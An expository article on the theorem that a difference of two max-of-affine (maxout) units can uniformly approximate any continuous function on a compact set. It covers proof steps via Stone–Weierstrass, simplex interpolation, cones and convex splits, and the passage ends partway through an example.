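# How two max-of-affine units can approximate any continuous function, and what that result leaves open

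## What the theorem states

A universal approximation theorem states that, for any continuous function and any margin of error, a family of functions contains a member that stays within that margin. The family is usually the set of functions that one kind of neural network can compute. The best-known theorems of this type date from 1989 and concern networks of many simple units, which each take in several numbers and put out one. *Maxout Networks* (2013), by Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues at the University of Montreal, presents a version in which the network always has two units. The paper is mainly about a new unit for training with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the theorem and a sketch of its proof take up about half a page.

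Two units are enough because the theorem does not limit the size of each unit. A few definitions specify what "size" means and what kind of approximation the theorem guarantees.

### Definitions

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, written a·x + b. Here x is a list of d inputs, a is a list of d weights, b is a number, and a·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The graph is a straight line when d = 1 and a plane when d = 2.

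A max-of-affine unit evaluates k affine functions at the same input and outputs the largest of the k results:

h(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, aₖ·x + bₖ)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the maxout unit. It has k pieces, and Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) call k its rank in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*. With one input and two pieces, max(x, −x) is the absolute value |x|, and max(0, x) is the ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks. In general, a ReLU unit outputs the larger of 0 and one affine function of its input. With more pieces, a maxout unit can approximate curves such as x² more closely. For example, its pieces could be the five tangent lines to x² at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The tangent at t is the line 2tx − t², which lies below x² by (x − t)². Every point in [−1, 1] is within 1/4 of a tangent point, so the unit falls short of x² by at most 1/16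 on that interval.

Without the constants b₁, …, bₖ, every unit outputs 0 at x = 0 whatever its weights, so no combination of these units could come near a function whose value there is 5.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex functions*, write this as f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) for every θ between 0 and 1, and call f concave if −f is convex. Every max-of-affine unit h is convex. At a point between x and y, one of the unit's k affine functions attains the maximum, and its value there is a weighted average of its values at x and y. Those two values are at most h(x) and h(y), so h at that point is at most the same weighted average of h(x) and h(y).

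A compact set, in ordinary space, is a set that is bounded and contains its boundary, such as the interval [−1, 1] or a solid cube with its faces. The uniform error ε of an approximation is the largest gap between the function and its approximation anywhere on the set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts this strict standard with average squared error over a distribution of inputs, which can be small even when the approximation is inaccurate in regions where inputs rarely fall.

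### The theorem and the order of its quantifiers

A two-unit network computes h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are max-of-affine units. With every condition in place, the theorem runs as follows. Let C be a compact set in d-dimensional space. For every continuous function f from C to the real numbers, and every ε > 0, there exist a number k and two max-of-affine units h₁ and h₂ with k pieces each, such that

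|f(x) − (h₁(x) − h₂(x))| < ε for every x in C.

The theorem takes the function f and the error ε as given, and k and the weights depend on both. No single k works for every continuous function. To see why, suppose k is fixed and f(x) = sin(2πmx) on [0, 1], which reaches the values 1 and −1 alternately, 2m times in all. An approximation with error below 1 must have the same sign as f at each of these extremes, so it must change sign at least 2m − 1 times. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that a unit with k pieces has at most k linear regions, so it bends at most k − 1 times along a line. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore consists of at most 2k − 1 straight segments, each of which crosses zero at most once. When m > k, no two-unit network with k pieces per unit can approximate f with error below 1.

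The 2013 wording makes this dependence easy to overlook. Goodfellow and colleagues state the theorem in terms of two hidden units and leave out k. They give the condition in the text introducing the theorem, where they allow each unit arbitrarily many affine components, and at the end of the proof sketch, where they note that k generally goes to infinity as ε goes to 0. *Kafnets* (2017) includes the condition in the theorem, requiring k to be sufficiently large, but extends the claim to functions with several outputs, for which two units are not enough. If each output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ plus a constant, then any three outputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, which three arbitrary target functions do not. Two units per output are enough.

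Each affine function has d weights and one constant, each unit has k affine functions, and there are two units, which makes 2k(d + 1) adjustable numbers. The subtraction at the end adds none. Subtracting the same affine function from every piece of both units leaves h₁ − h₂ unchanged, so one piece can always be set to zero and (2k − 1)(d + 1) numbers are enough. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784, and a two-unit network with five pieces per unit has 7,850 adjustable numbers. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used two hidden layers, each with 1,200 affine functions in groups of five. Each layer therefore had 240 small units, while the theorem uses two large ones.

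The proof has two steps. The first approximates f to within ε throughout C by a piecewise-linear function g, meaning a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. The second writes g as the difference of two convex piecewise-linear functions, each of which is the maximum of finitely many affine functions and so is a single max-of-affine unit. The second step is exact, so all of the error comes from replacing f with g. For the first step, Goodfellow and colleagues cite the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which gives conditions under which a family of functions can approximate every continuous function on a compact set. For the second, they cite a 2004 theorem by Shuning Wang.

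### The classical theorems

The older theorems reach the same conclusion by adding units instead of enlarging them. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied weighted sums

α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N),

in which σ is one fixed continuous function of a single variable that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Cybenko proved that such sums can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to any accuracy, with no limit on the number of terms N or on the size of the weights. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it on every compact set for every non-decreasing σ of this shape, continuous or not, and stated plainly that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy takes. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward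 Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, settled which functions σ will serve. Under mild regularity conditions, the sums can approximate every continuous function exactly when σ is not a polynomial. That covers the ReLU unit, which an earlier theorem of Hornik's for bounded σ does not. They also showed that the constants θ are indispensable in general: sums of terms sin(w·x) without constants are all odd functions, and no odd function can approximate the cosine on [−1, 1].

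These theorems don't cover a max-of-affine unit with many pieces, because it is not a one-variable function applied to a single affine function. *Max-plus Operators Applied to Filter Selection and Model Pruning in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that they don't cover a closely related unit either, and uses the two-unit argument for it instead. The 2013 theorem still follows easily from the classical result for ReLU units. A weighted sum of ReLU units that approximates f can be split into the terms with positive weights and the terms with negative weights. A positively weighted sum of p ReLU units equals the largest of the 2ᵖ affine functions obtained by keeping some of the terms and dropping the rest, so each group amounts to one max-of-affine unit. This reduces the number of units to two, but the number of pieces may rise exponentially.

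The small number of units is therefore a poor measure of the network's size. Leshno and colleagues remark that one can build a single continuous σ so intricate that one unit, with suitable weights, approximates any continuous function of one variable on any interval. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* notes that with more than one input, no single hidden layer with a fixed number of units is universal, even if σ may change from one target to the next. It then gives a specially constructed σ for which two hidden layers of fixed size are universal. In each of these cases, few units suffice because the units themselves are complex.

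### Why one unit is not enough

A network with a single max-of-affine unit outputs c·h(x) + e for some numbers c and e. The output is convex if c is positive or zero and concave if c is negative, however many pieces the unit has. A single unit can approximate any convex function, as the tangent lines to x² illustrate, but *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists its inability to learn non-convex functions as a limitation.

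The function sin(πx) on [−1, 1] shows how large the failure can be. It equals 0 at −1, 1 at 1/2 and 0 at 1, and the middle point is a weighted average of the outer ones: 1/2 = (1/4)(−1) + (3/4)(1). Suppose a convex function g stays within ε of sin(πx). Convexity gives

g(1/2) ≤ (1/4)g(−1) + (3/4)g(1) ≤ ε,

because g is at most ε at both ends. But g(1/2) must be at least 1 − ε. Hence 1 − ε ≤ ε, and ε is at least 1/2. For a concave g the same argument works upside down at the point −1/2, where the sine equals −1, using −1/2 = (3/4)(−1) + (1/4)(1). So every one-unit network, with any number of pieces and either sign on its output, misses sin(πx) by at least 1/2 somewhere on the interval. The bound is not even tight. Replacing the point −1 by −1/2 in the convex case, with 1/2 = (1/3)(−1/2) + (2/3)(1), raises it to 2/3, and the mirror image does so in the concave case.

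Two small units do much better. Let h₁(x) = max(−2x − 2, 2x) and h₂(x) = max(0, 4x − 2). The graph of h₁ − h₂ runs in straight lines from 0 at x = −1 to −1 at x = −1/2, then to 1 at x = 1/2 and 0 at x = 1. Its largest distance from sin(πx) is about 0.21, with two pieces per unit and eight adjustable numbers in all. h₁ bends the graph upwards at −1/2 and subtracting h₂ bends it downwards at 1/2, so the network can have both a valley and a peak, which no convex or concave function can.

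### Why the set must be compact

The theorem is false on an unbounded set. Along any ray x₀ + tu, with x₀ and u fixed and t growing, each affine piece of a two-unit network is a straight line in t. In each unit, the line with the largest slope (or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest constant) eventually stays above the others, so both units and their difference become affine. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the corresponding fact for all ReLU networks, that any ray from the origin eventually enters one linear region and never leaves it.

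No two-unit network can therefore approximate x² on the whole line. Far enough out, the network equals A + Bx for some numbers A and B, and x² − A − Bx grows without limit. For example, the five-piece unit built from tangent lines outputs 2x − 1 beyond x = 1, so its error is (x − 1)², which is 81 at x = 10. Forty-one tangent lines at the same spacing would bring the error back to 1/16 on [−10, 10], but it would grow again outside that interval. Approximation on the whole line can also fail for bounded functions such as sin(x), because any function that is eventually affine differs from sin(x) by at least 1 at points arbitrarily far out.

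van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that neural networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on all of space, and gives sin(x) and the exponential function as counterexamples for the usual units. Some functions do allow it. van Nuland proves that weighted sums of units of a broad class, ReLU included, can uniformly approximate on the whole space every continuous function that fades to 0 far from the origin. By the grouping argument above, two-unit networks can do so too.

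A compact domain must be closed as well as bounded. The function 1/x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out, but no two-unit network can approximate it uniformly there, because 1/x grows without bound near 0 and the network stays bounded. This cannot happen on a closed, bounded interval, where every continuous function is bounded.

The condition is usually mild in applications. Hornik and colleagues observe that it holds whenever the possible inputs are bounded, as pixel intensities between 0 and 1 are. But k is chosen after f, C and ε are fixed, so the guarantee covers only that particular C. The theorem gives no bound on the error for inputs outside it.

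## Replacing the function by a piecewise-linear one

The first step of the proof replaces f with a piecewise-linear function g that stays within ε of it everywhere on C. With one input, this can be as simple as marking a few points on the graph of f and joining neighbours with straight lines. Take f(x) = sin(πx) on [−1, 1] and mark the points at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, where f equals 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The four segments between them have slopes −2, 2, 2 and −2. The two middle segments lie on one line, so g has three regions:

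- g(x) = −2x − 2 on [−1, −1/2],
- g(x) = 2x on [−1/2, 1/2],
- g(x) = −2x + 2 on [1/2, 1].

This is the difference h₁ − h₂ from the earlier example, with its uniform error of about 0.21. Between 0 and 1/2, the gap is sin(πx) − 2x, which is largest where its slope, π cos(πx) − 2, is zero, at x ≈ 0.280. There the sine is 0.771 and the line is at 0.561. The other three segments are mirror images, so they have the same largest gap.

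Joining points on the graph does not give the smallest possible error. If the bends stay at ±1/2 but the peak rises from 1 to 1.138 and the valley drops to −1.138, the error falls to about 0.14. But joining points requires only a few values of f.

The general theorem must also handle any continuous function f, however irregular, and functions of several inputs, where a marked point has no left and right neighbour to join it to. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem proves that a suitable g always exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. Interpolation on a grid and a maximum of cones both give explicit formulas.

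### The Stone–Weierstrass theorem

Goodfellow and colleagues cite the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for this step without specifying which form they mean, and *Max-plus Operators Applied to Filter Selection and Model Pruning in Neural Networks* repeats the step unchanged. The form matters because the best-known one does not apply to piecewise-linear functions.

That form concerns algebras, which are families of functions closed under sums, products and multiplication by constants. UCLA's *Stone-Weierstrass Theorem* (2023), a set of lecture notes, adds two conditions. At every point, some member of the family must be nonzero, and for any two distinct points, some member must take different values at them. If a family of continuous functions on a compact set meets all these conditions, its members can approximate any continuous function on the set to any accuracy. Polynomials meet them, but piecewise-linear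 functions do not, because the product of x with itself is x², which is not affine on any interval.

The proof of the algebra form shows how to get around this. It uses products only to obtain absolute values, by approximating |z| with polynomials in z. One such sequence, defined by P₀ = 0 and Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ + (z² − Pₙ²)/2, converges uniformly to |z| on [−1, 1]. Absolute values then give maxima and minima, since max(u, v) = (u + v + |u − v|)/2 and min(u, v) = (u + v − |u − v|)/2. The rest of the argument uses only maxima and minima, and piecewise-linear functions are already closed under both.

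To check this closure, let g₁ and g₂ be piecewise-linear with N₁ and N₂ regions, and overlay the two sets of regions. Each overlap is again convex, and both functions are affine on it. Their difference g₁ − g₂ is also affine there, so the overlap splits into at most two convex parts, one where g₁ ≥ g₂ and one where g₁ ≤ g₂. Both max(g₁, g₂) and min(g₁, g₂) are therefore piecewise-linear with at most 2N₁N₂ regions.

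A lattice is a family of functions that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Let L be a lattice of continuous functions on a compact set C, and let f be a continuous function on C. Suppose that for every two points x and y in C, some member of L equals f at both. Then, by the lattice form of the theorem, for every ε > 0 some member of L lies within ε of f everywhere on C.

Affine functions are enough to meet the two-point condition. For distinct x and y, the function

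a(z) = f(x) + (f(y) − f(x)) · ((z − x)·(y − x)) / ‖y − x‖²

equals f(x) at z = x and f(y) at z = y. Here ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the two points. If x = y, the constant f(x) will do.

A subset of C is open if, for each of its points, it also contains all sufficiently close points of C. The proof uses the fact that whenever a collection of open sets covers a compact set, finitely many of them already cover it. The proof has four steps.

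1. **Match f at two points.** Fix a point x in C. For every y in C, let a_y be an affine function that equals f at x and at y.
2. **Cover C and take a finite minimum.** Let U_y be the set of points z where a_y(z) < f(z) + ε. This set is open because a_y and f are continuous, and it contains y because a_y(y) = f(y). The sets U_y together cover C, so finitely many of them do, say those for y₁, …, y_m. Let g_x be the minimum of the corresponding m affine functions. Every z in C lies in one of the chosen sets, so g_x(z) < f(z) + ε throughout C. All m functions equal f(x) at x, so g_x(x) = f(x).
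3. **Cover C again.** Each point x now has its own function g_x, which is nowhere too high but may be far too low away from x. Let V_x be the set of points z where g_x(z) > f(z) − ε. It is open and contains x, so finitely many of these sets cover C, say those for x₁, …, x_n.
4. **Take a finite maximum.** Let g be the maximum of the n functions g_x for these points. Every z lies in one of the chosen sets V_x, so g(z) > f(z) − ε. None of the n functions reaches f + ε anywhere, so g does not either. Hence |f − g| < ε on all of C.

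*Project on the Stone-Weierstrass Theorem* (Alayont, 2005) takes the finite maximum first, while lecture notes from McGill University start with the minimum, as here. Either order works. Taking the minimum first makes g a maximum of minima of affine functions, which is piecewise-linear by the closure argument.

For sin(πx) with ε = 1/4, three lines are enough. Start at x = 1/2, where f = 1. The line through the points at −1/2 and 1/2 is 2z, and the line through those at 1/2 and 1 is −2z + 2. Their minimum is never more than 0.21 above the sine, and it is less than 1/4 below the sine everywhere to the right of about −0.6. For the remaining stretch start at x = −1, where f = 0. The single line −2z − 2, through the points at −1 and −1/2, is close enough there and never too high elsewhere. The result is

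g(z) = max(−2z − 2, min(2z, −2z + 2)),

which is exactly the function obtained earlier by joining the five points.

This example works because the lines were well chosen. The proof doesn't show how to choose them or how many regions are needed, since the covering property guarantees only that the number of sets is finite. If f has Lipschitz constant λ, we can bound the number of affine functions the proof uses. No affine function in step 1 is steeper than λ, so a_y − f changes at a rate of at most 2λ, and U_y contains all points of C closer than ε/(2λ) to y. The same reasoning applies to V_x. If C has a set of M points such that every point of C is closer than ε/(2λ) to one of them, the proof can use those M points both times, which gives M minima of M affine functions each. These M² affine functions are enough, but far more than f requires. The advantage of the lattice form is that it covers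 every continuous function on every compact set, whatever the set's shape.

### Interpolation on a grid of simplices

Joining points on the graph when there are several inputs requires dividing the domain into cells on which an affine function can match f at every corner. An affine function of d inputs has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so a cell should have d + 1 corners. Such a cell is called a simplex, which is an interval for d = 1, a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3. Squares don't work because they have one corner too many. If f is 0 at three corners of a square and 1 at the fourth, the only affine function that matches the three zeros is 0 everywhere, so it doesn't match f at the fourth corner.

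A grid of squares becomes a grid of triangles once a diagonal cuts each square in two. The general version cuts each d-dimensional cube into simplices by the order of the coordinates. Suppose x lies in a cube with lowest corner p and side s, and let uᵢ = (xᵢ − pᵢ)/s, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far x has advanced along the i-th side. Starting from p, move to the opposite corner of the cube one side at a time, taking the sides in order of decreasing uᵢ. This path visits d + 1 corners v₀, v₁, …, v_d, which are the corners of a simplex containing x. Write u₍₁₎ ≥ u₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ u₍d₎ for the sorted values. The interpolant is

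g(x) = (1 − u₍₁₎) f(v₀) + (u₍₁₎ − u₍₂₎) f(v₁) + … + u₍d₎ f(v_d).

For u = (0.7, 0.2) in the plane, the path goes from the lower left corner to the lower right and then to the upper right, and the weights on f at these corners are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Two neighbouring simplices share all the corners of their common face, so their affine functions agree there and g is continuous.

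Since the weights add up to 1, f(x) − g(x) is the weighted average of the differences f(x) − f(vᵢ). Its size is at most that of the largest difference, so the error at x is at most the amount by which f varies within one cell. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so for every ε > 0 there is a distance η > 0 such that f changes by less than ε between any two points closer than η. If the diagonal of the cubes, s√d, is below η, the error is below ε.

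As an example with two inputs, take f(x) = x₁x₂ on the unit square, with the whole square as the only grid cell. The corner values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the formula gives g(x) = min(x₁, x₂). The largest error is 1/4, at the centre, where g is 1/2 and f is 1/4. The variation bound guarantees only that the error is at most 1.

The University of Notre Dame's *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of course notes, carries out the construction for Lipschitz functions on the unit interval and the unit square. On the square, g is a weighted sum of ramps, each of which rises from 0 to 1 across one cell and stays at 1 beyond it. The sum is affine on either side of a diagonal of each square, so it again interpolates on triangles. The notes leave more than two inputs as an exercise, which the formula above solves. Their proof compares both f(x) and g(x) with the value at a corner and adds the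 two gaps, so its grid is finer than necessary. On the interval, it uses a spacing of ε/(2λ). But the error at a point that divides a segment of length s in the proportion θ to 1 − θ is at most 2θ(1 − θ)λs ≤ λs/2, so a spacing of 2ε/λ, four times as wide, is enough.

For sin(πx), λ is π and s is 1/2, so this bound is π/4, or about 0.79. The actual error of 0.21 is much smaller because the sine is smooth. For a function with a second derivative, a standard bound is s²/8 times the largest absolute value of that derivative, which gives 0.31 here. With nine equally spaced points instead of five, the actual error falls to 0.07.

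The method has two limitations. First, it splits each cube into d! simplices, which is 2 for a square, 6 for a three-dimensional cube and 3,628,800 for ten inputs. Second, it requires the value of f at every corner of every cell that touches C. This is no problem if C is a box, but if C is a disc or a set of scattered pieces, some corners lie outside it and one must first extend f to them. By Tietze's theorem, a continuous extension always exists.

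### The maximum of cones

The third method uses only values of f at points of C, and these points need not form a grid. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant λ, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in C. Choose finitely many points in C such that every point of C is within a distance δ of at least one of them, and call the set of chosen points P. Define

g(x) = the maximum over p in P of f(p) − λ‖x − p‖.

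With two inputs, the graph of each term is a cone pointing upwards, with its tip on the graph of f above p and sides that fall away with slope λ. Since f cannot fall faster than λ, no cone rises above f anywhere on C, and so g(x) ≤ f(x). In the other direction, let p be a chosen point within δ of x. Then g(x) is at least f(p) − λδ, and f(p) is at least f(x) − λδ. Together these give

0 ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ 2λδ for every x in C,

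with equality to f at the chosen points. Balázs (2025), in *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions*, proves this bound in a more general form. The starting point was a 1934 theorem of McShane, in which the maximum (strictly, the supremum) runs over all points of C and reproduces f exactly. Balázs's observation is that finitely many well-spread points lose at most a fixed multiple of λδ.

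With more than one input, ordinary cones are round, so their maximum is not piecewise-linear. Cones based on the max-norm solve this. The max-norm ‖x − p‖_∞ is the largest of the coordinate differences |xᵢ − pᵢ|, so it is the maximum of the 2d affine functions xᵢ − pᵢ and pᵢ − xᵢ. The cone f(p) − λ‖x − p‖_∞ is therefore the minimum of 2d affine functions, and its graph is a pyramid with 2d flat faces. The maximum of these pyramids is a maximum of minima of affine functions, as in the lattice proof, but with 2d affine functions in each minimum instead of M.

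The bound 2λδ still holds if λ and δ are both measured in the max-norm. If they are measured in Euclidean distance, which can be up to √d times the max-norm, the pyramids need a slope of √d·λ to stay below f, and Balázs's bound becomes (1 + √d)λδ. For the 784 inputs of a 28 × 28 image, the factor rises from 2 to 29.

With one input the two norms coincide, and the cones are tents with sides of slope ±λ. For sin(πx) and the five points used before, λ is π and δ is 1/4. The bound is π/2 (about 1.57), and the actual error is about 0.57, at x ≈ 0.09, where the tents centred at 0 and 1/2 meet. That is almost three times the error of joining the points with straight lines. With nine points the error falls only to 0.40, compared with 0.07 for straight lines. The tents do worse because they fall with slope λ between neighbouring points even where f is nearly flat.

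The upper counterpart, the minimum over p of f(p) + λ‖x − p‖, lies above f, so any function with this Lipschitz constant and these values at the chosen points lies between the two. The gap between them is at most 2λδ at any x, so their average stays within λδ of f. These bounds are useful when f is known only at scattered points. Balázs takes the tips from the data points when estimating functions from noisy data.

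Not every continuous function has a Lipschitz constant. The square root on [0, 1] has none, because its slope grows without limit near 0. The construction still works with a small allowance. For every continuous f on a compact set and every ε > 0, there is a number λ such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε + λ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in C.

Points closer than the distance η from uniform continuity satisfy this condition because f changes by less than ε between them. For points farther apart, λ = 2B/η is enough, where B is the largest value of |f|. For the square root, λ = 1/(4ε) works. With this λ, every cone stays below f + ε, and g is at least f − ε − 2λδ, so δ = ε/(2λ) keeps g within 2ε of f. This proves the first step for every continuous function on every compact set, with an explicit formula for g.

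### Paraboloids, which give the two units directly

A variant in the same paper removes the need for a separate second step. Replace λ‖x − p‖ in each cone by (λ/δ)‖x − p‖², with ordinary distance, so that the cones become paraboloids. Expanding the square gives ‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every p, so it can move outside the maximum, and only affine functions remain inside. The function ‖x‖² is convex, and the maximum of its tangent planes at the points of P approximates it, just as the tangent lines approximated x² earlier. The result is a two-unit network h₁ − h₂ with

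h₁(x) = the maximum over p in P of f(p) − (λ/δ)‖p‖² + (2λ/δ) p·x,

h₂(x) = the maximum over p in P of −(λ/δ)‖p‖² + (2λ/δ) p·x.

Each unit has one piece for each chosen point. Balázs bounds the error by 3λδ, and a direct calculation improves this to λδ. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest chosen point, so that r ≤ δ. The tangent planes fall short of ‖x‖² by exactly r², which makes h₁(x) − h₂(x) the maximum over p of

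f(p) − (λ/δ)(‖x − p‖² − r²).

For the nearest point this equals f(p), which is at least f(x) − λδ. A chosen point at distance t from x contributes at most f(x) + λ(t − (t² − r²)/δ). If t ≤ δ, the factor multiplying λ is at most t, and so at most δ, because r ≤ t. If t > δ, the factor is at most r²/δ, which is also at most δ. So the network never exceeds f(x) + λδ.

This formula proves the theorem for Lipschitz functions, but the approximation is crude. For sin(πx) with the same five points, h₁ − h₂ is a staircase, flat around each marked point, with steps of slope 4π (about 12.6) near the midpoints between them. Its error is 0.71, close to the bound of 0.79. The weights 2λp/δ also grow as δ shrinks. For smooth functions, Balázs also uses the gradient of f at each chosen point, which makes the error proportional to δ² instead of δ. Interpolation is as accurate for smooth functions and needs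 no gradients, but it produces a single function g, which still has to be written as the difference of the two units.

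## Splitting the piecewise-linear function into two units

The second step of the proof writes the piecewise-linear function g exactly as h₁ − h₂. There are infinitely many ways to do this, because adding the same convex piecewise-linear function to both units leaves the difference unchanged. The splits vary widely in their number of pieces. For the median of eleven numbers, one general construction produces a unit with about 40 million pieces, while the best split has 462 pieces in each unit.

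### One input

With one input, the split takes only a little arithmetic. Let a + sx be the affine function that g follows at the left end, let t₁, t₂, … be the points where g has a kink, and let cᵢ be the change of slope at tᵢ. Then

g(x) = a + sx + c₁ max(0, x − t₁) + c₂ max(0, x − t₂) + …

The terms with positive cᵢ, which create the upward kinks, go into h₁ together with a + sx. The terms with negative cᵢ, which create the downward kinks, go into h₂ with their signs reversed. Both functions are convex because their slopes never decrease.

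The interpolant of sin(πx) through five points starts as −2x − 2. Its slope rises by 4 at −1/2 and falls by 4 at 1/2. So

h₁(x) = −2x − 2 + 4 max(0, x + 1/2) = max(−2x − 2, 2x),

h₂(x) = 4 max(0, x − 1/2) = max(0, 4x − 2),

which is the two-unit network from the beginning. With nine points, the interpolant has upward kinks at −3/4, −1/2 and −1/4 and downward kinks at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each unit then has four pieces. Those of h₁ have slopes of about −2.83, −1.17, 1.17 and 2.83, and those of h₂ have slopes of 0, 1.66, 4 and 5.66.

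A function with N regions has N − 1 kinks, so the two units have N + 1 pieces in total. No split uses fewer pieces. Since h₁ = g + h₂ and the slope of h₂ never decreases, the slope of h₁ must rise at every upward kink of g by at least as much as the slope of g does. Tran and Wang (2022), in *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions*, prove that this smallest split is also unique, apart from adding the same affine function to both units.

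N can be much larger than the number of different affine functions in g, because g can use the same affine function on several separate regions. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) shows that a function of one input can have nearly n² regions with only n different lines. The two units for such a function need nearly n² pieces in total.

### Kinks that end

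With two inputs, kinks run along lines, and these lines can end. One of Tran and Wang's examples is g(x) = max(0, min(x₁, x₂)), which equals x₂ in the lower half of the positive quadrant, x₁ in the upper half and 0 elsewhere. Its kinks lie on three rays from the origin. It bends upwards along the positive x₁- and x₂-axes and downwards along the diagonal between them.

The rule for one input would put the kinks on the two half-axes into h₁, but no piecewise-linear function has kinks on these two rays alone. Over one anticlockwise turn around the origin, the changes in the gradient (the list of slopes in each direction) must add up to zero, because the gradient returns to its starting value. For g, the changes are (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero. Without the change at the diagonal, (1, −1), the other two add up to (−1, 1).

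So h₁ needs another kink, one that contributes (1, −1). A ray from the origin towards (−1, −1) does this, and h₂ must have the same kink so that it cancels in the difference. The result is

g(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) − max(x₁, x₂).

Tran and Wang call this step balancing. It is easy when all the kinks meet at one point. When they meet at many points, the kinks added at one point run into the others, so a general construction has to avoid or absorb these collisions.

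### The max-min form

One general construction first writes g as a minimum of maxima of affine functions. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the distinct affine functions that g uses, and suppose g is defined on a convex domain, such as a box or the whole space.

1. **Cut the domain into cells.** Cut along every hyperplane on which two of the affine functions are equal. (A hyperplane is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three.) Within a cell, the order of ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ by size never changes, and g equals the same one of them throughout.
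2. **Take one maximum per cell.** For each cell Q, let q be the maximum of those ℓⱼ that are no larger than g on Q. Many cells produce the same q, and one copy of each is enough. Call the different ones q₁, …, q_m.
3. **Take the minimum.** Then g = min(q₁, …, q_m) everywhere.

By construction, q equals g on its own cell, so the minimum is never above g. We still need to show that no q falls below g outside its cell. Let y be a point in the cell Q and x any other point, and consider g along the straight segment from y to x, together with the chord joining its values at the two ends. If g starts at least as steeply as the chord, then its first affine function is at or above g at x. Otherwise g drops below the chord and must return to it by x. The affine function on which it returns is steeper than the chord, so it lies below g at y and at or above g at x. Either way, some ℓⱼ is at most g at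 y and at least g at x. Since the order of the affine functions is fixed within Q, ℓⱼ is at most g on all of Q, so it is one of the functions in q. Hence q(x) ≥ ℓⱼ(x) ≥ g(x).

The cutting in step 1 is necessary. Let g be 0 for x₁ ≤ 0 and max(x₁, 10x₁ − |x₂| − 5) for x₁ ≥ 0. If the half-plane x₁ ≤ 0 is left uncut, the only affine pieces of g that are at most 0 on all of it are 0 and x₁. Their maximum at (1, 0) is 1, but g is 5 there.

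Once g is a minimum of maxima, a short identity gives the split. Let S = q₁ + … + q_m. The smallest qᵢ is the one whose removal from S leaves the most, so

g = S − max(S − q₁, …, S − q_m).

Thus h₁ is the sum of all the qᵢ, and h₂ is the largest sum that leaves one of them out. Both are convex because sums and maxima of convex functions are convex.

For the sine interpolant, the three affine functions are −2x − 2, 2x and −2x + 2. The left and middle cells both give max(−2x − 2, 2x), and the right cell gives −2x + 2. The split is therefore

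h₁(x) = max(−2x − 2, 2x) + (−2x + 2) = max(−4x, 2),

h₂(x) = max(2x, −2x + 2).

This is the earlier split with −2x + 2 added to both units.

The lattice proof and the maximum of pyramids produce a maximum of minima instead. We can then apply the identity to −g, which is a minimum of maxima, and swap the two units. The choice of form affects the number of affine pieces. For example, max(0, min(x₁, x₂)) can be written as the minimum of maxima min(max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)). The identity then gives h₁ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with four pieces, and h₂ = max(0, x₁, x₂), with three. If we start from the maximum of minima, we get max(0, −x₁, −x₂) − max(−x₁, −x₂), where the first unit has three pieces and the second has two. Adding x₁ + x₂ to both of these units gives the balanced split above.

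Wang took the same route in *General Constructive Representations for Continuous Piecewise-Linear Functions* (2004), the paper on which Goodfellow and colleagues rely. Wang starts from the max-min form, there called the lattice representation, turns it into a difference of two convex functions, and then rewrites that difference with nested absolute values. The split is an intermediate step in that paper, and it holds for every continuous piecewise-linear function in any number of dimensions. Xu, van den Boom and colleagues credit Tarela and Martinez (1999) with the formal proof that the max-min and min-max forms always exist. The split is older than both papers. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich call it a folklore fact in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) and trace it to papers from 1986 and 1987.

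### Adding units multiplies their pieces

In the max-min split, h₁ is a sum of maxima, but a single unit must be one maximum. To convert a sum, choose one affine function from each maximum and add them up, in every possible way:

max(a₁, …, aₖ) + max(b₁, …, bₗ) = the maximum of all aᵢ + bⱼ.

The sum of a unit with k pieces and a unit with l pieces has up to kl pieces. If one unit depends only on x₁ and the other only on x₂, all kl are necessary. With ten inputs and one five-piece unit for each, the sum needs 5¹⁰ pieces, or about 9.8 million.

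Often many of the combinations are superfluous. Koutschan, Ponomarchuk and Schicho (2024), in *Representing Piecewise-Linear Functions by Functions with Minimal Arity*, work out the example

max(0, x, y) + max(0, −x, −y).

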